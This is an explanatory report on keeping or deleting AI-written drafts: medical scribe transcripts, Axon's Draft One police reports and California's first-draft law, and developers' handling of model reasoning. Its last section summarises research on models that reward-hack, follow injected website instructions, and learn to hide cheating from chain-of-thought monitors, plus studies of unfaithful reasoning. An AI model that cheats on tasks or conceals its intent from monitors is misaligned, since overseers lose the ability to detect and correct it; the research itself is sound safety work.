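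Byrne therefore sees "scant justification" for keeping audio once an accurate note is in the chart. He recommends a written deletion policy that the clinic follows every time. Deleting every recording on the same schedule is much easier to defend than deleting one after a patient complains, which looks like destroying evidence (spoliation).

Apart from lawsuits, another reason to delete drafts is to protect the privacy of patients' relatives. Patients talk about their relatives, and doctors have always left some of that out of the chart. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* points out that scribes capture these remarks without the relatives' consent. The remarks can also end up in the draft. If a doctor removes a sentence about a brother's drinking before signing, a hospital that keeps the draft still has that sentence.

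Byrne's argument is weaker for drafts than for audio, because a note that differs from the recording may mean that the doctor missed something, while a note that differs from the draft usually means that the doctor read the draft and changed it. That is useful evidence for a doctor accused of signing without looking. The draft could also hurt the doctor's case. If it mentioned chest pain and the doctor took that out, the patient's lawyer will want to know why. But a clinic that deletes every draft loses the helpful ones as well.

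### The argument for keeping

Goodman and Morgan made the best-known case against deletion in "Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?" (New England Journal of Medicine, December 2025). According to IPCSG's *AI Medical Scribes*, a summary on a prostate cancer blog, they report that most American institutions, and perhaps all, delete transcripts once the note is final. That gives clinicians enough time to edit but destroys the transcript before a patient's lawyer would typically sue. They based this estimate on conversations with colleagues and in professional networks, because hospitals generally haven't published their policies. The retention periods that some hospitals do publish are consistent with the estimate.

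Goodman and Morgan mainly object that without transcripts nobody can check how often scribes make mistakes or how often doctors catch them. They give the example of an invented patient whose back pain feels "like fire across the side" and hurts when touched, but doesn't get worse when he moves. The scribe reduces this to musculoskeletal back pain, and the plan is physical therapy. The lost details could point to shingles without a rash, but a doctor reading the note later would have no reason to suspect it because the note is coherent.

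They also object that AI companies may keep de-identified transcripts (those with identifying details removed) to build new products while hospitals destroy theirs. Microsoft's own account supports part of this, since it describes a service built into Dragon Copilot that de-identifies millions of transcripts and notes for AI development. The vendor may therefore be able to study how its scribe performs long after the hospital no longer can.

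Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026), in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, want hospitals to use transcripts for clinical audit, in which reviewers check what doctors did against guidelines. They would delete the audio once the transcript has been checked, and store the transcript under a code instead of the patient's name. They accept that doctors who fear surveillance might start speaking with auditors in mind, and they want audits kept separate from discipline. They add that a transcript showing sound reasoning may help a doctor in court, though not in every dispute. Their paper is a policy proposal, and they have not yet shown that such audits make patients safer.

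Patients may also have an interest in what hospitals delete. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* argues that deleting transcripts can erase patients' accounts in their own words, which are easier to ignore when only the doctor's version survives. It acknowledges that keeping transcripts carries privacy and legal risks. Patients' interest is mainly in the transcript, because the draft is already a summary.

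Hospitals can keep AI drafts without putting them in the chart. Alaap Shah, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, recommends sorting the material into three categories. Content that a clinician has reviewed goes in the medical record, drafts and advisory text follow a retention policy, and system logs and confidence scores go into technical files. Shah wants the AI system's record kept in a separate repository that the hospital can use to show it managed the risk responsibly. His colleague Jim Flynn warns that keeping too much also puts the hospital at risk in court.

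A separate repository works well to keep doctors from reading an old draft and following it. It protects much less against lawsuits, because lawyers can also ask for files outside the chart. Goodman and Morgan suggest that the law may shield transcripts that a hospital uses strictly for quality improvement, and that hospitals could permanently de-identify others. They think new legal protection may be necessary for transcripts that researchers can still link to a patient. Until legislators provide it, a hospital that keeps drafts for research takes a legal risk mostly to benefit future patients, so it isn't surprising that hospital lawyers advise against keeping them.

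### What researchers learned from the drafts

Some researchers have managed to compare drafts with final notes. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* covers 248 visits, with trainees producing about three-quarters of the notes. The scribe wrote 44,589 words. Clinicians then added 18,140 words and deleted 2,274, or about eight words added for each one deleted. They deleted nothing in at least half of the notes. The study reports 54,140 words in the final notes, about 6,300 fewer than these figures imply, so the counts may not all cover the same text. That discrepancy is far too small to explain why clinicians added so much more than they deleted.

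Emergency doctors may add examination findings or plans that nobody said aloud, which a scribe that works from sound can't know, so the scribe didn't necessarily leave out a third of what it heard. The lack of deletions may mean that the drafts contained little that was wrong, or that the clinicians were quicker to notice missing text than to question text that was already there.

Clinicians elsewhere cut far more. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) counted everyday and clinical terms in drafts and final notes. It classed 175 clinicians (84.5%) as moderate editors and 28 (13.5%) as heavy editors. Moderate editors reduced everyday terms by an average of 16.5 and clinical terms by 19.2, while heavy editors reduced them by 133.2 and 142.1, probably because they restructured whole drafts. Since both kinds of term fell,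 the clinicians were doing more than translating patients' language into medical language. In the section on the history of the illness, they removed a median of 71.4% of everyday terms, so little of the patient's own wording was likely to survive there.

Edits can also change how certain a note sounds. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) looked at passages that clinicians had replaced and found that they added hedging more often than they removed it. Such an edit would change "pneumonia" to "possible pneumonia". The pattern differed between vendors, which a hospital would want to know before buying a scribe. If clinicians are correcting drafts that sound too certain, a doctor who signs without reading closely will tend to leave too much certainty in the chart. The signed notes couldn't have revealed any of this, because a reader who sees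 only "possible pneumonia" can't tell whether the hedge came from the doctor or the software.

Not every edit corrects an AI error. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians corrected errors and restored missing details, but also rewrote accurate text to suit their specialty or to support a bill. The same researchers had earlier found that clinicians edited most notes before signing, with the heaviest edits in the assessment and plan, where the doctor interprets the problem and decides what to do.

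Comparing a draft with the signed note doesn't reveal errors that remain in both. If the scribe omits an allergy and the doctor doesn't notice, the two texts match. *For the record*, a review of the research, warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to recognise that something is missing. It also reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes made with speech recognition. These figures are encouraging about human review, but they aren't error rates for current scribes, which also use a language model to select what to include.

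Researchers can measure accuracy more directly by staging appointments, since they know what the actors said. In one test of five scribes, described in the New York Times article, the notes averaged three potentially serious errors each. A study led by the Veterans Health Administration, summarised in NEJM Clinician, had 11 scribes and three human clinicians write notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Six raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. Such tests can measure the quality of the drafts but not what a tired doctor corrects at the end of a real clinic.

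A hospital can learn about errors in AI drafts without keeping a permanent archive. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, researchers asked physicians to rate 10 drafts on 2 different days over three weeks, noting wrong inclusions, omissions, hallucinations (statements the AI made up) and bias. This approach costs little and requires storing less data. However, it relies on physicians to notice errors they might also miss when signing, and the results of a short pilot soon go out of date. Atiku cites tests by an English health service body in which suppliers' accuracy varied over time because they kept updating their software.

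The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) recommends repeated accuracy checks in its *Initial Best Practices for Ambient Listening Technology for Clinical Documentation* (2025). It advises hospitals to ask how often clinicians have to make corrections until accuracy reaches a set level, then switch to random reviews. It also recommends linking the summary to the original transcript and keeping transcripts accessible for as long as the system allows. A hospital that deletes everything except the signed note at signature can't do random reviews of past notes, so it would have to choose which notes to review before the clinician signs.

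### England and Canada

NHS England runs the health service in England. Its *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows a hospital or surgery to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless it needs them longer to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. The hospital or surgery must pause deletion if a patient asks for her data. Her right of access covers audio, transcripts, notes and summaries, so she could get a recording that UCSF Health would refuse her, provided she asks before it is deleted. NHS England stopped updating the site hosting this guidance in March 2026, so hospitals should look for newer guidance before relying on it.

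The NHS guidance also applies something like the amendment norm to transcripts. If a doctor wrongly says during a visit that a patient has diabetes, an accurate transcript will contain the mistake. NHS England doesn't expect anyone to rewrite the transcript, but if the hospital keeps it, the hospital's records must show that the information is wrong, so that nobody bases a decision on it or copies it elsewhere. If the hospital deletes the transcript, it only needs to correct the summary.

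The Canadian Medical Protective Association, which advises and defends doctors, is more cautious about giving a general answer. Its *AI Scribes* (2023, revised December 2025) says that doctors must keep the final chart entry, but that most of the provincial colleges that regulate doctors don't generally address whether recordings and transcripts must stay in the chart too. Doctors should therefore follow their own college, and those who work in hospitals should help find ways to keep any clinically relevant information that may be required.

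Quebec's medical college, the Collège des médecins du Québec, has gone furthest towards deletion. According to the CMPA, the college's guidance suggests that recordings and verbatim transcripts are drafting aids, which doctors should destroy after finalising the chart entry. The CMPA describes no exception for monitoring a tool's accuracy like the one in the NHS guidance. A Quebec clinic that followed the college's guidance strictly would have to check the scribe's accuracy before finalising each note or rely on tests done elsewhere.

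### A scratch note or a first entry?

A doctor's scratch note is a private memory aid that nobody else acts on, so throwing it away after writing the proper note deceives no one. An unsigned AI draft is similar if only the clinician who will sign it can see it and she reads it carefully. Requiring her to mark every change as an amendment would fill the chart with wrong doses and misheard symptoms that never affected anyone's care. For the purposes of the chart, Quebec's comparison with a drafting aid is mostly right.

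The comparison with scratch notes is weaker on authorship. A doctor writes her own scratch note and knows what she meant, whereas software wrote the draft, and she may sign it after a quick look. If she changes nothing, the draft is effectively the medical record. The emergency department figures suggest that much of a scribe's wording reaches the final note, so a hospital has good reason to know what the scribe wrote, even if the next doctor who treats the patient doesn't.

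The draft should count as a first entry as soon as anyone other than the signing clinician can act on it. Suppose a nurse opens the unsigned note, reads "twice a day" and gives a second dose, and the doctor then changes it to "once". The nurse needs the earlier words to remain readable, for the same reason that signed words should. A hospital can avoid most such cases by hiding unsigned drafts from other staff, as UCSF Health does, and can save the earlier version whenever it lets others see a draft.

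The hospital could sensibly keep a random sample of the remaining drafts outside the chart, with their transcripts and signed notes, for long enough to check them. That would preserve far less private conversation than keeping everything, and it would let the hospital see whether doctors are repeatedly correcting or missing the same mistake.

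## What happened when police reports were drafted by AI and the drafts were not kept?

Some American police officers now use software that drafts their reports from body camera audio. The best-known product is Draft One, made by Axon, which also makes Tasers and police body cameras. Axon launched it in spring 2024, and until at least late 2025 Draft One kept no copy of what the AI had written. Once an officer had edited the draft, pasted it into the department's files and closed the browser tab, nobody could compare the finished report with the AI's version.

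### From the recording to the report

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how a report is drafted. When an officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads to Axon Evidence, the company's online store for recordings, where software transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can ask for a draft. The officer picks one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length between about 200 and 800 words. A language model then writes the narrative from the transcript. The model doesn't use the video, so the draft includes a gesture or a smell only if somebody mentioned it.

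The officer can add such details by typing or speaking before the model starts. Draft One suggests what to add, and the model incorporates the officer's notes into the narrative. Axon doesn't store these notes, and the audit trail shows only that the officer supplied some.

The draft contains a bracketed placeholder wherever the transcript lacks a fact, for the officer to fill in. The officer can request a longer or shorter version, add details, discard the draft, or insert it into the report and edit it. Departments can require officers to change at least 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the words. They can also have the software plant absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of "highly trained squirrels", which officers must delete before they can submit the report. By default, Draft One is off for felonies and for incidents that ended in an arrest, but a department can turn it on for both.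 At the end, officers type their names under a statement that they have reviewed the report and are willing to testify to its accuracy.

The word-count rule is a weak test of careful reading. Because moving or deleting words counts as a change, an officer could meet a 10% threshold by rearranging a few sentences without checking any of the facts.

### What the Electronic Frontier Foundation found

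In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation of Draft One. That spring it had sent public records requests to dozens of police agencies it believed were using the product. According to EFF's companion guide, it asked for AI-assisted reports, audit logs, software settings, contracts, training materials, policies, evaluations and emails with Axon. Some agencies were open with their records, while others quoted high fees or said the law exempted their settings from disclosure. California exempts police reports from public release altogether.

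Many departments couldn't find the reports that AI had helped to write. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida could, because its officers end every such report with a disclosure that names Axon's Draft One. A keyword search there found more than 3,000 reports from December 2024 to March 2025, although EFF cut its request to 10 because of the price. Axon had been tracking which reports used Draft One, but the police in Frederick, Colorado, couldn't see that information. When they had trouble answering a journalist's request, Axon exported the list for them.

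The reports EFF obtained contained only the finished text. Draft One had saved neither the AI's draft nor any later version. The audit logs recorded when an officer requested a draft, signed the acknowledgement or changed a setting, but not the wording. If a report described a "threatening gesture", a reader couldn't tell whether the officer had added it or the AI had guessed it from the audio. EFF also asked what the AI does when a person says "yeah" just to show they are listening, since a draft could present that as a confession.

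Axon had also told the Frederick police about a bug that, on at least three occasions, let officers get around the safeguards against submitting unread drafts. Because the drafts weren't kept, a department couldn't check afterwards whether officers had changed the AI's text in those reports.

EFF believes police shouldn't use AI to write reports at all, and its article is openly hostile to Axon. But the article's central finding doesn't depend on that view, because Axon said the same thing about its own product.

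### Axon's reasons

At a roundtable quoted by EFF, Axon's product manager for generative AI said that the company didn't store the original draft "by design". He said Axon didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches for our customers and our attorney's offices". He added that text pasted into another company's records system never reached Axon's cloud, so departments needn't worry about extra copies. EFF takes this to mean that Axon wanted to spare police from having to give drafts to judges and defence lawyers. The remark about disclosure supports that reading, but the concern about copies is also reasonable, because police reports name victims and witnesses and a second copy needs its own protection and deletion date. According to Axon's guide, the draft stays in the browser so that reports don't end up outside the department's own records system.

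Another Axon official compared Draft One to a word processor, pointing out that officers who type their own reports don't have to save every draft. EFF answered that a typed report has one author, while a Draft One report starts with text from Axon's product that the officer then edits. EFF's argument is stronger, because an officer who deletes her own sentence knows why she wrote it, but she may not know why the AI wrote a sentence, or may not notice it.

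Axon's position is stronger than the word-processor comparison suggests. The department still has the recording, so a lawyer can check the report against what people said. The officer vouches for the final text, whoever drafted it. A draft may also contain a false accusation that the officer rightly deleted, and keeping the draft preserves that damaging claim. These are better reasons to restrict access to drafts than to destroy them, because a lawyer who finds a mistake in the report can't tell from the recording whether the officer introduced it or missed it in the AI's draft.

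### Can people make up for the missing draft?

Without the draft, the officer's memory is the only evidence of who wrote what, and using the software may make that memory worse. In RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), the criminologist and former police officer Ian Adams argues that writing is a form of thinking, so officers who review a text instead of writing it will probably remember less of the event. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, worries about an officer in court who can say only that the AI wrote the report and he signed it. Both cite general research on writing and memory but don't describe any experiment on how well officers remember AI-drafted reports.

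Officers may also misjudge their own use of the tool. In a randomised trial, Adams found that Draft One saved no time, although Axon had advertised savings of 82%. About half of the officers still said that it had saved them time. Axon now claims only that the tool cuts the time in half, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026). If officers can be wrong about how long they spent on a report, a department should be wary of relying on their memory of how carefully they edited it.

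Supervisors are the next check, since a sergeant normally approves a report before it goes further. Adams and colleagues tested this check in *A Good College Essay but a Bad Police Report* (May 2026) with 92 reviewers, all sergeants or above, who had spent an average of 21.8 years approving reports. The reviewers made 354 assessments of 80 reports from a randomised trial without knowing which reports involved AI. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), officers had drafted 20 of the 80 with Draft One.

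The reviewers did no better than chance at identifying the AI-assisted reports. They rated those reports significantly lower for accuracy (p = 0.038), which means that a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time if AI made no difference. Adams estimates that the effect would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. The researchers found no reliable difference in overall quality. Readability software rated the AI-assisted reports as more complex and harder to read.

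The accuracy result is suggestive but not conclusive. The researchers tested six qualities, and the p-value of 0.038 for accuracy would not be significant after a standard correction for six tests. The AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six, which the researchers cite as further evidence (p = 0.031). But that calculation treats the six scores as independent, and a reviewer who dislikes a report will tend to mark it down on several qualities at once. The ratings also measure how accurate the reports seemed to reviewers, not how many facts were wrong.

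For anyone who wants to rely on human review, the approval rates matter more than the ratings. The police managers who reviewed the reports rated the AI-assisted ones as less accurate and less complete, but approved them just as often as the others. They approved only about 22% of each group. The ACLU's conclusion that AI doesn't fool experienced police managers is therefore too generous.

A disclosure on the report would tell the sergeant that AI was involved, but not which sentences the AI wrote or whether the officer had changed any of them. She could find out by comparing the report with the AI's draft. As with medical scribes, she would still need the recording to find anything missing from both texts.

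### California's first-draft rule

California now requires police to keep the AI draft of a report. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the trade publication Police1. The bill added section 13663 to the California Penal Code.

The section defines a first draft as "the initial document or narrative produced solely by artificial intelligence". The official report is the final version, which the officer signs. If an officer uses AI for any part of an official report, the agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report. It must also keep, for the same period, an audit trail that identifies both the person who used the AI and any video or audio footage the report was based on.

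Each agency must also have a policy that requires the report to name every AI program used and state that AI wrote it "either fully or in part". The policy must require the officer to sign the report to confirm that the facts are true and correct. The section sets no penalty for an agency that loses a draft and doesn't specify what a court should do about a report whose draft is missing.

Under the section, only the official report counts as an officer's statement, not an AI-assisted draft. If the AI writes that a suspect ran away and the officer corrects this to "walked away", a defence lawyer shouldn't be able to present the draft as the officer's earlier, contradictory account, because the officer never adopted it. This rule addresses part of Axon's worry about keeping drafts, but it doesn't make them secret or settle whether defendants can get them.

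The bill originally went much further. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB524* (2025), as Senator Arreguín introduced it in February 2025, would have required agencies to keep every draft before the final report, in a way that allowed "ready access". The software would have had to save every change the officer made to the AI's text, and the audit trail would have named whoever made it.

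By late June the bill covered only the first draft, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 524* (2025). The committee's summary no longer lists the person who made changes as part of the audit trail, but the same document reprints older wording that does. Anyone who learned about the bill from material of that period may therefore wrongly believe that California agencies must log each editor. The final law also makes the agency responsible for maintaining the audit trail, whereas the introduced version put that duty on the software.

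The California Public Defenders Association, which sponsored the bill, argued that prosecutors usually rely almost entirely on police reports when they file charges, so people who use those reports need to know how AI contributed. The Peace Officers Research Association of California opposed the bill because it feared that disclosures would make honest reports look unreliable, that keeping drafts would cost money, and that officers might be accused of misconduct over paperwork mistakes. It also objected that the definition of AI could cover a spell-checker.

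The law's definition now covers systems that draft narratives from body or dashboard camera recordings or turn an officer's dictation into an AI-enhanced narrative. This largely resolves the complaint about spell-checkers. The objection about storage is also weaker for a single text file per report than for a complete history of edits.

The sponsor told the committee that Draft One could already do everything the bill required and that agencies would only need to adjust its settings. But the bill required keeping drafts, and Draft One didn't keep them. After Newsom signed the bill, EFF wrote that police would have to save the drafts themselves or stop using Draft One unless Axon changed it, which Axon did.

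### What a first draft and a final report show together

Suppose an officer questions a man about a stolen bicycle, and the man keeps saying "yeah" to show that he is listening. The official report reads "He admitted taking the bicycle," but the recording shows that he didn't. If the AI's draft contains the same sentence, the AI made the mistake and the officer missed it or accepted it. If the draft doesn't contain it, somebody probably added it later, and the department has a more serious question to ask the officer. Comparing drafts with final versions across hundreds of reports would also show whether some officers hardly edit at all.

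The comparison can also mislead, most easily when the officer generates more than one draft. Suppose the first draft doesn't mention an admission. The officer discards it, adds "he confessed" to the notes and generates a second draft, which contains the sentence about the bicycle. California's definition refers to the initial document, so the agency keeps the draft without the sentence. The officer would appear to have typed the sentence into the report himself, when the AI wrote it from his note.

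Axon defines the original as the initial version that the user reviews before inserting it. This definition leaves unclear whether Draft One keeps a draft that the officer discarded. Draft One's audit trail has an entry for each draft that the software successfully generates, so an auditor can see whether there were several. A department could find out what the software keeps by discarding a test draft, generating another and downloading the saved text.

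Even with a single draft, it can be unclear what the officer contributed, because Axon doesn't store the officer's notes. If the draft says that a man smelled of alcohol and nobody mentioned alcohol on the recording, either the officer put it in the notes or the AI invented it. The draft looks like the AI's work, but its most important fact may have come from the officer. Keeping the notes with the draft would show where the detail came from, but California doesn't require it.

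Edits between the first draft and the final report also disappear. Most of them don't matter, and officers might write less freely if they knew someone could read every sentence they deleted. But the two texts don't show who made each change, so stronger wording that a sergeant requested or added herself looks like the officer's own edit. Medicare's instructions for amended medical records require the author and date of every change, and California could have required the same without making police save every intermediate version.

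Text from outside Draft One is harder to trace. Many departments use another company's records system, so officers copy the narrative out of Axon's software and paste it in. An officer can then add a paragraph from a general-purpose chatbot, which will look like the officer's own writing when the AI draft is compared with the final report. Read literally, California's definition of AI covers systems that work from recordings and dictation, so it also excludes a chatbot that works from typed notes. Officers can also copy up to half of a Draft One draft, in pieces of 250 characters, before they have to sign the software's acknowledgement.

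| Part of the record | Bill as introduced | California law | Draft One with retention on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI draft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Later AI drafts | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Officer's edits along the way | Yes | No | No |
| Person who used the AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person who made each change | Yes | No | Not in its Draft One log entries |
| Source recordings | Video | Video and audio, if any | Yes |
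| Officer's typed or spoken notes | Not specified | Not specified | No, only whether there were any |

The saved draft also differs slightly from what the officer saw while editing. Draft One adds headers, footers and deliberate errors after the AI has finished, and Axon leaves them out of the saved original. This is the right choice for a record of raw output, because an auditor might otherwise blame the AI for the deliberate errors.

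### Where things stand in late 2026

Axon scheduled its draft retention feature for December 2025, and the May 2026 guide explains how to use it. The feature is off by default because, according to Axon, a department should update its policies and retention schedule before it starts storing drafts. Once an administrator turns it on, authorised staff can download the unedited drafts as text files marked as AI-generated, and the audit trail records every download, deletion and change to the retention settings.

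A California department can turn the feature on and still break the law. An optional Axon setting deletes a draft when the department deletes the recordings it was based on. If the department keeps reports longer than recordings, this setting deletes the draft too early. Axon warns customers in this position to leave the setting off and keep all drafts indefinitely. Axon Records, the company's records system, also deletes the whole draft when a department redacts a narrative as part of a partial seal, which hides some of a record. Axon advises anyone who wants to keep the draft to download it first.

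Axon has also fixed one of the faults EFF reported. In 2025, EFF found no way for a department to export a list of everyone who used Draft One. The current guide describes a report that shows usage across all of a department's users.

There appears to be no public count of how many California agencies have turned on draft retention. Outsiders can't easily check by asking for drafts, because California exempts police reports from release. The software settings may be easier to get, since police in Campbell, California, gave EFF a screenshot of theirs before the law took effect. Requesting the same screen now would show whether a department retains drafts, and the audit trail would show when it turned retention on.

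Utah required police to disclose AI use before California did, according to Kiowa County Press. *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (2026), from the research organisation CNA, compares AI laws that affect police in four states. Utah's law focuses on disclosure, Texas's on transparency and banned uses, and Colorado's on discrimination by high-risk systems. CNA describes only California's as directly covering police reports, including the retention of drafts.

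Wyoming has no law that specifically requires disclosure or retention, according to *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (SmarterArticles, 2026), which draws on local reporting. Police in Casper, Evanston and Sheridan were testing AI tools there in August 2026. In Michigan, a small but growing number of departments use AI for reports, according to *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (ABC 10 News, 2026).

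Some prosecutors have set their own rules. In a memo quoted by EFF, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refused to accept any police narrative written with AI assistance. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reported in November that prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, had emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in written narratives. A refusal like King County's avoids the question of drafts if officers comply, but the sergeants in Adams's study couldn't have told prosecutors which officers had not complied.

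In Heber City, Utah, a body camera picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, and the AI-drafted report said the officer had turned into a frog. The error became famous because the police talked about it. SmarterArticles points out that such a mistake is fairly safe because nobody would believe it. A draft that misreports "yeah" as a confession is more dangerous, and if an officer corrects it and the department doesn't keep the draft, nobody else will learn that the software made the mistake.

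## Why do developers keep a model's full reasoning but show users a summary?

Companies that make large language models use a model's full reasoning themselves but give customers a summary or nothing. This is roughly the reverse of the first version of Axon's Draft One, which kept the finished police report and discarded the AI's text.

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The clinic's model, for example, might change "three times a day" to "twice" in these steps. A model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and each token depends on the ones before it, so the written steps serve as working memory. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that, with the design behind nearly all leading models, any long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through this text. The model can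 do shorter reasoning without writing anything.

### What customers receive

Most people use these models inside a product, and the product's developer decides how much reasoning to display. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't give those developers the full reasoning either.

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes. Anthropic's newer models return no readable reasoning by default. Anthropic also withholds some passages for safety reasons and returns them as separate encrypted blocks. Several models may refuse a request to repeat their reasoning in the answer, and the refusal is labeled "reasoning_extraction". AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, whereas the Claude 4 models that followed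 returned a summary.

OpenAI doesn't show raw reasoning either. It provides a summary on request, but customers may first have to verify their organisation to get summaries from the latest models. Google returns only the final answer by default, according to its *Gemini thinking*. Customers can turn on summaries, although a simple request may not produce one.

All three companies charge for the full reasoning, including the part customers can't read. The token count is therefore one of the few clues to how much a summary leaves out. OpenAI reports the exact count with each response and says it can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. A customer who gets a 200-word summary of 20,000 tokens can tell that most of the text is missing, but not which parts.

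Customers often do receive the full reasoning in encrypted form, because the model may need it to continue a conversation. Anthropic puts an encrypted copy in a field called the signature. The customer sends it back unchanged with the next request, and Anthropic's server decrypts it. Google also uses an encrypted signature. OpenAI returns encrypted reasoning when the customer has chosen not to let it store the response. When customers allow storage, OpenAI and Google can keep earlier reasoning on their servers for as long as their retention rules specify.

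In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes searching his own logs from Anthropic's coding tool for the reasoning and finding a 600-character signature but no text. A clinic could likewise have the complete original in its files but be unable to read it because it is encrypted. The encrypted copy might still help in a dispute, but only if the AI company still had the key and either agreed to decrypt the copy or was forced to by a court.

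### Reasons for two versions

OpenAI says openly that it worries about competitors copying its models through distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Full reasoning is useful for distillation because it shows how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. OpenAI removes earlier reasoning from a conversation if the customer moves to a less capable model or a different organisation, and describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation. Anthropic says only that summaries prevent "misuse", but its refusals to let customers extract reasoning suggest a similar concern.

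Raw reasoning may also contain text that a company wouldn't want in its product. A model might work through a dangerous procedure before declining to explain it, or repeat details from a patient's file that have nothing to do with her question. Speed is a more ordinary reason to send no reasoning at all. Anthropic tells developers that the answer starts to appear sooner if the server doesn't send the reasoning first.

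Developers read a model's full reasoning mainly because it can reveal misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues report that models that exploit flaws in their training, or follow malicious instructions hidden on a website, often write plainly that they are doing so, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Developers can have a second model read the reasoning and flag such passages. The safety report for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, calls the chain of thought "an important part of how we develop models and understand their misalignment".

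### The case for cleaning only the displayed copy

A company that showed users a model's raw reasoning would soon face complaints about it. The obvious remedy, training the model to write more acceptable reasoning, could backfire, as Bowen Baker and other OpenAI researchers explained in a March 2025 paper.

In one experiment, researchers trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. A second model read the first model's reasoning for signs that it intended to cheat, which worked better than watching only its actions. The researchers then penalized the first model during training when the second model judged its reasoning to be bad. The reasoning looked cleaner afterward, but much of the cheating continued and the second model caught less of it.

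Penalizing a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning can remove the evidence of cheating without stopping it. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it, and the score is the same either way. Cheating also still helps it pass the task.

The paper's advice was to leave the raw reasoning unedited and make any changes in a separate copy for users. A summariser can then remove dangerous passages without teaching the model to stop writing them. Anthropic's arrangement fits this advice in one respect, since the model that does the reasoning never receives the summary.

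Korbak and colleagues discussed this argument in a July 2025 paper with about 40 authors from competing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They compare the chain of thought to the numbers inside a model, which training shapes only through their effect on the final answer. Because training doesn't reward the reasoning for looking good, it can contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers.

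They also warn that a separate copy doesn't fully protect the raw text, because pressure can still reach it indirectly. The same parts of a model may produce both reasoning and answers, so training the answers to look good can also change the reasoning. People who rate answers may be swayed by reasoning they have seen. And if developers repeatedly use the reasoning to find and fix flaws in their training, they may end up selecting models whose reasoning reveals less.

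Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether to show users the raw text. Users could spot and report problems, but the company would come under legal and public pressure to make the reasoning "look safe". This is a reasonable concern about publishing the text, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from an investigator who reads it in confidence. A company with a commercial interest in secrecy may not carefully distinguish between publication and confidential access.

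They also allow exceptions to the rule of leaving the reasoning alone, because supervising it directly might sometimes make a model safe enough to justify some loss of visibility. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a different kind of training, which rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own answer, without a monitor judging whether the text looks acceptable. They tried it on three experimental models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and all three became easier to monitor. If the method also works on the largest commercial models, developers could train the reasoning, provided they don't reward it for looking innocent.

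### How good is the raw text as evidence?

Protecting the raw reasoning assumes that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Researchers usually test this by giving a model a multiple-choice question with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. If the model picks the wrong answer that the hint pointed to, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. A 2025 Anthropic study found that for some types of hint, the reasoning mentioned the hint's influence as little as 25% of the time.

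In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) ran a larger version of the experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose full reasoning is available because anyone can download and run them. He used 498 questions and six types of hint, including a leaked answer key. The models followed the hint to a wrong answer in 10,506 cases. Young then searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to the hint.

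| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

A person with only the answers would have found the hint in about a third of the cases, compared with nearly nine out of ten for a person with the reasoning, which is a strong argument for keeping the reasoning. The gap varied widely between models, and the share of cases where the hint appeared only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% with Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% with Step-3.5-Flash. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint.

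The figure of nearly nine out of ten is probably too high. Young's search terms included common words such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear for other reasons, especially in a text thousands of tokens long. Reasoning can also mention a hint without acknowledging that it decided the answer. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the search found related words in more than 97% of cases. But *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion study of nearly the same responses, used a language model to judge the full reasoning and rated only 53.9% of it faithful for the professor hint. Young reports separately that changing only the measuring method can shift such results by up to 30 percentage points.

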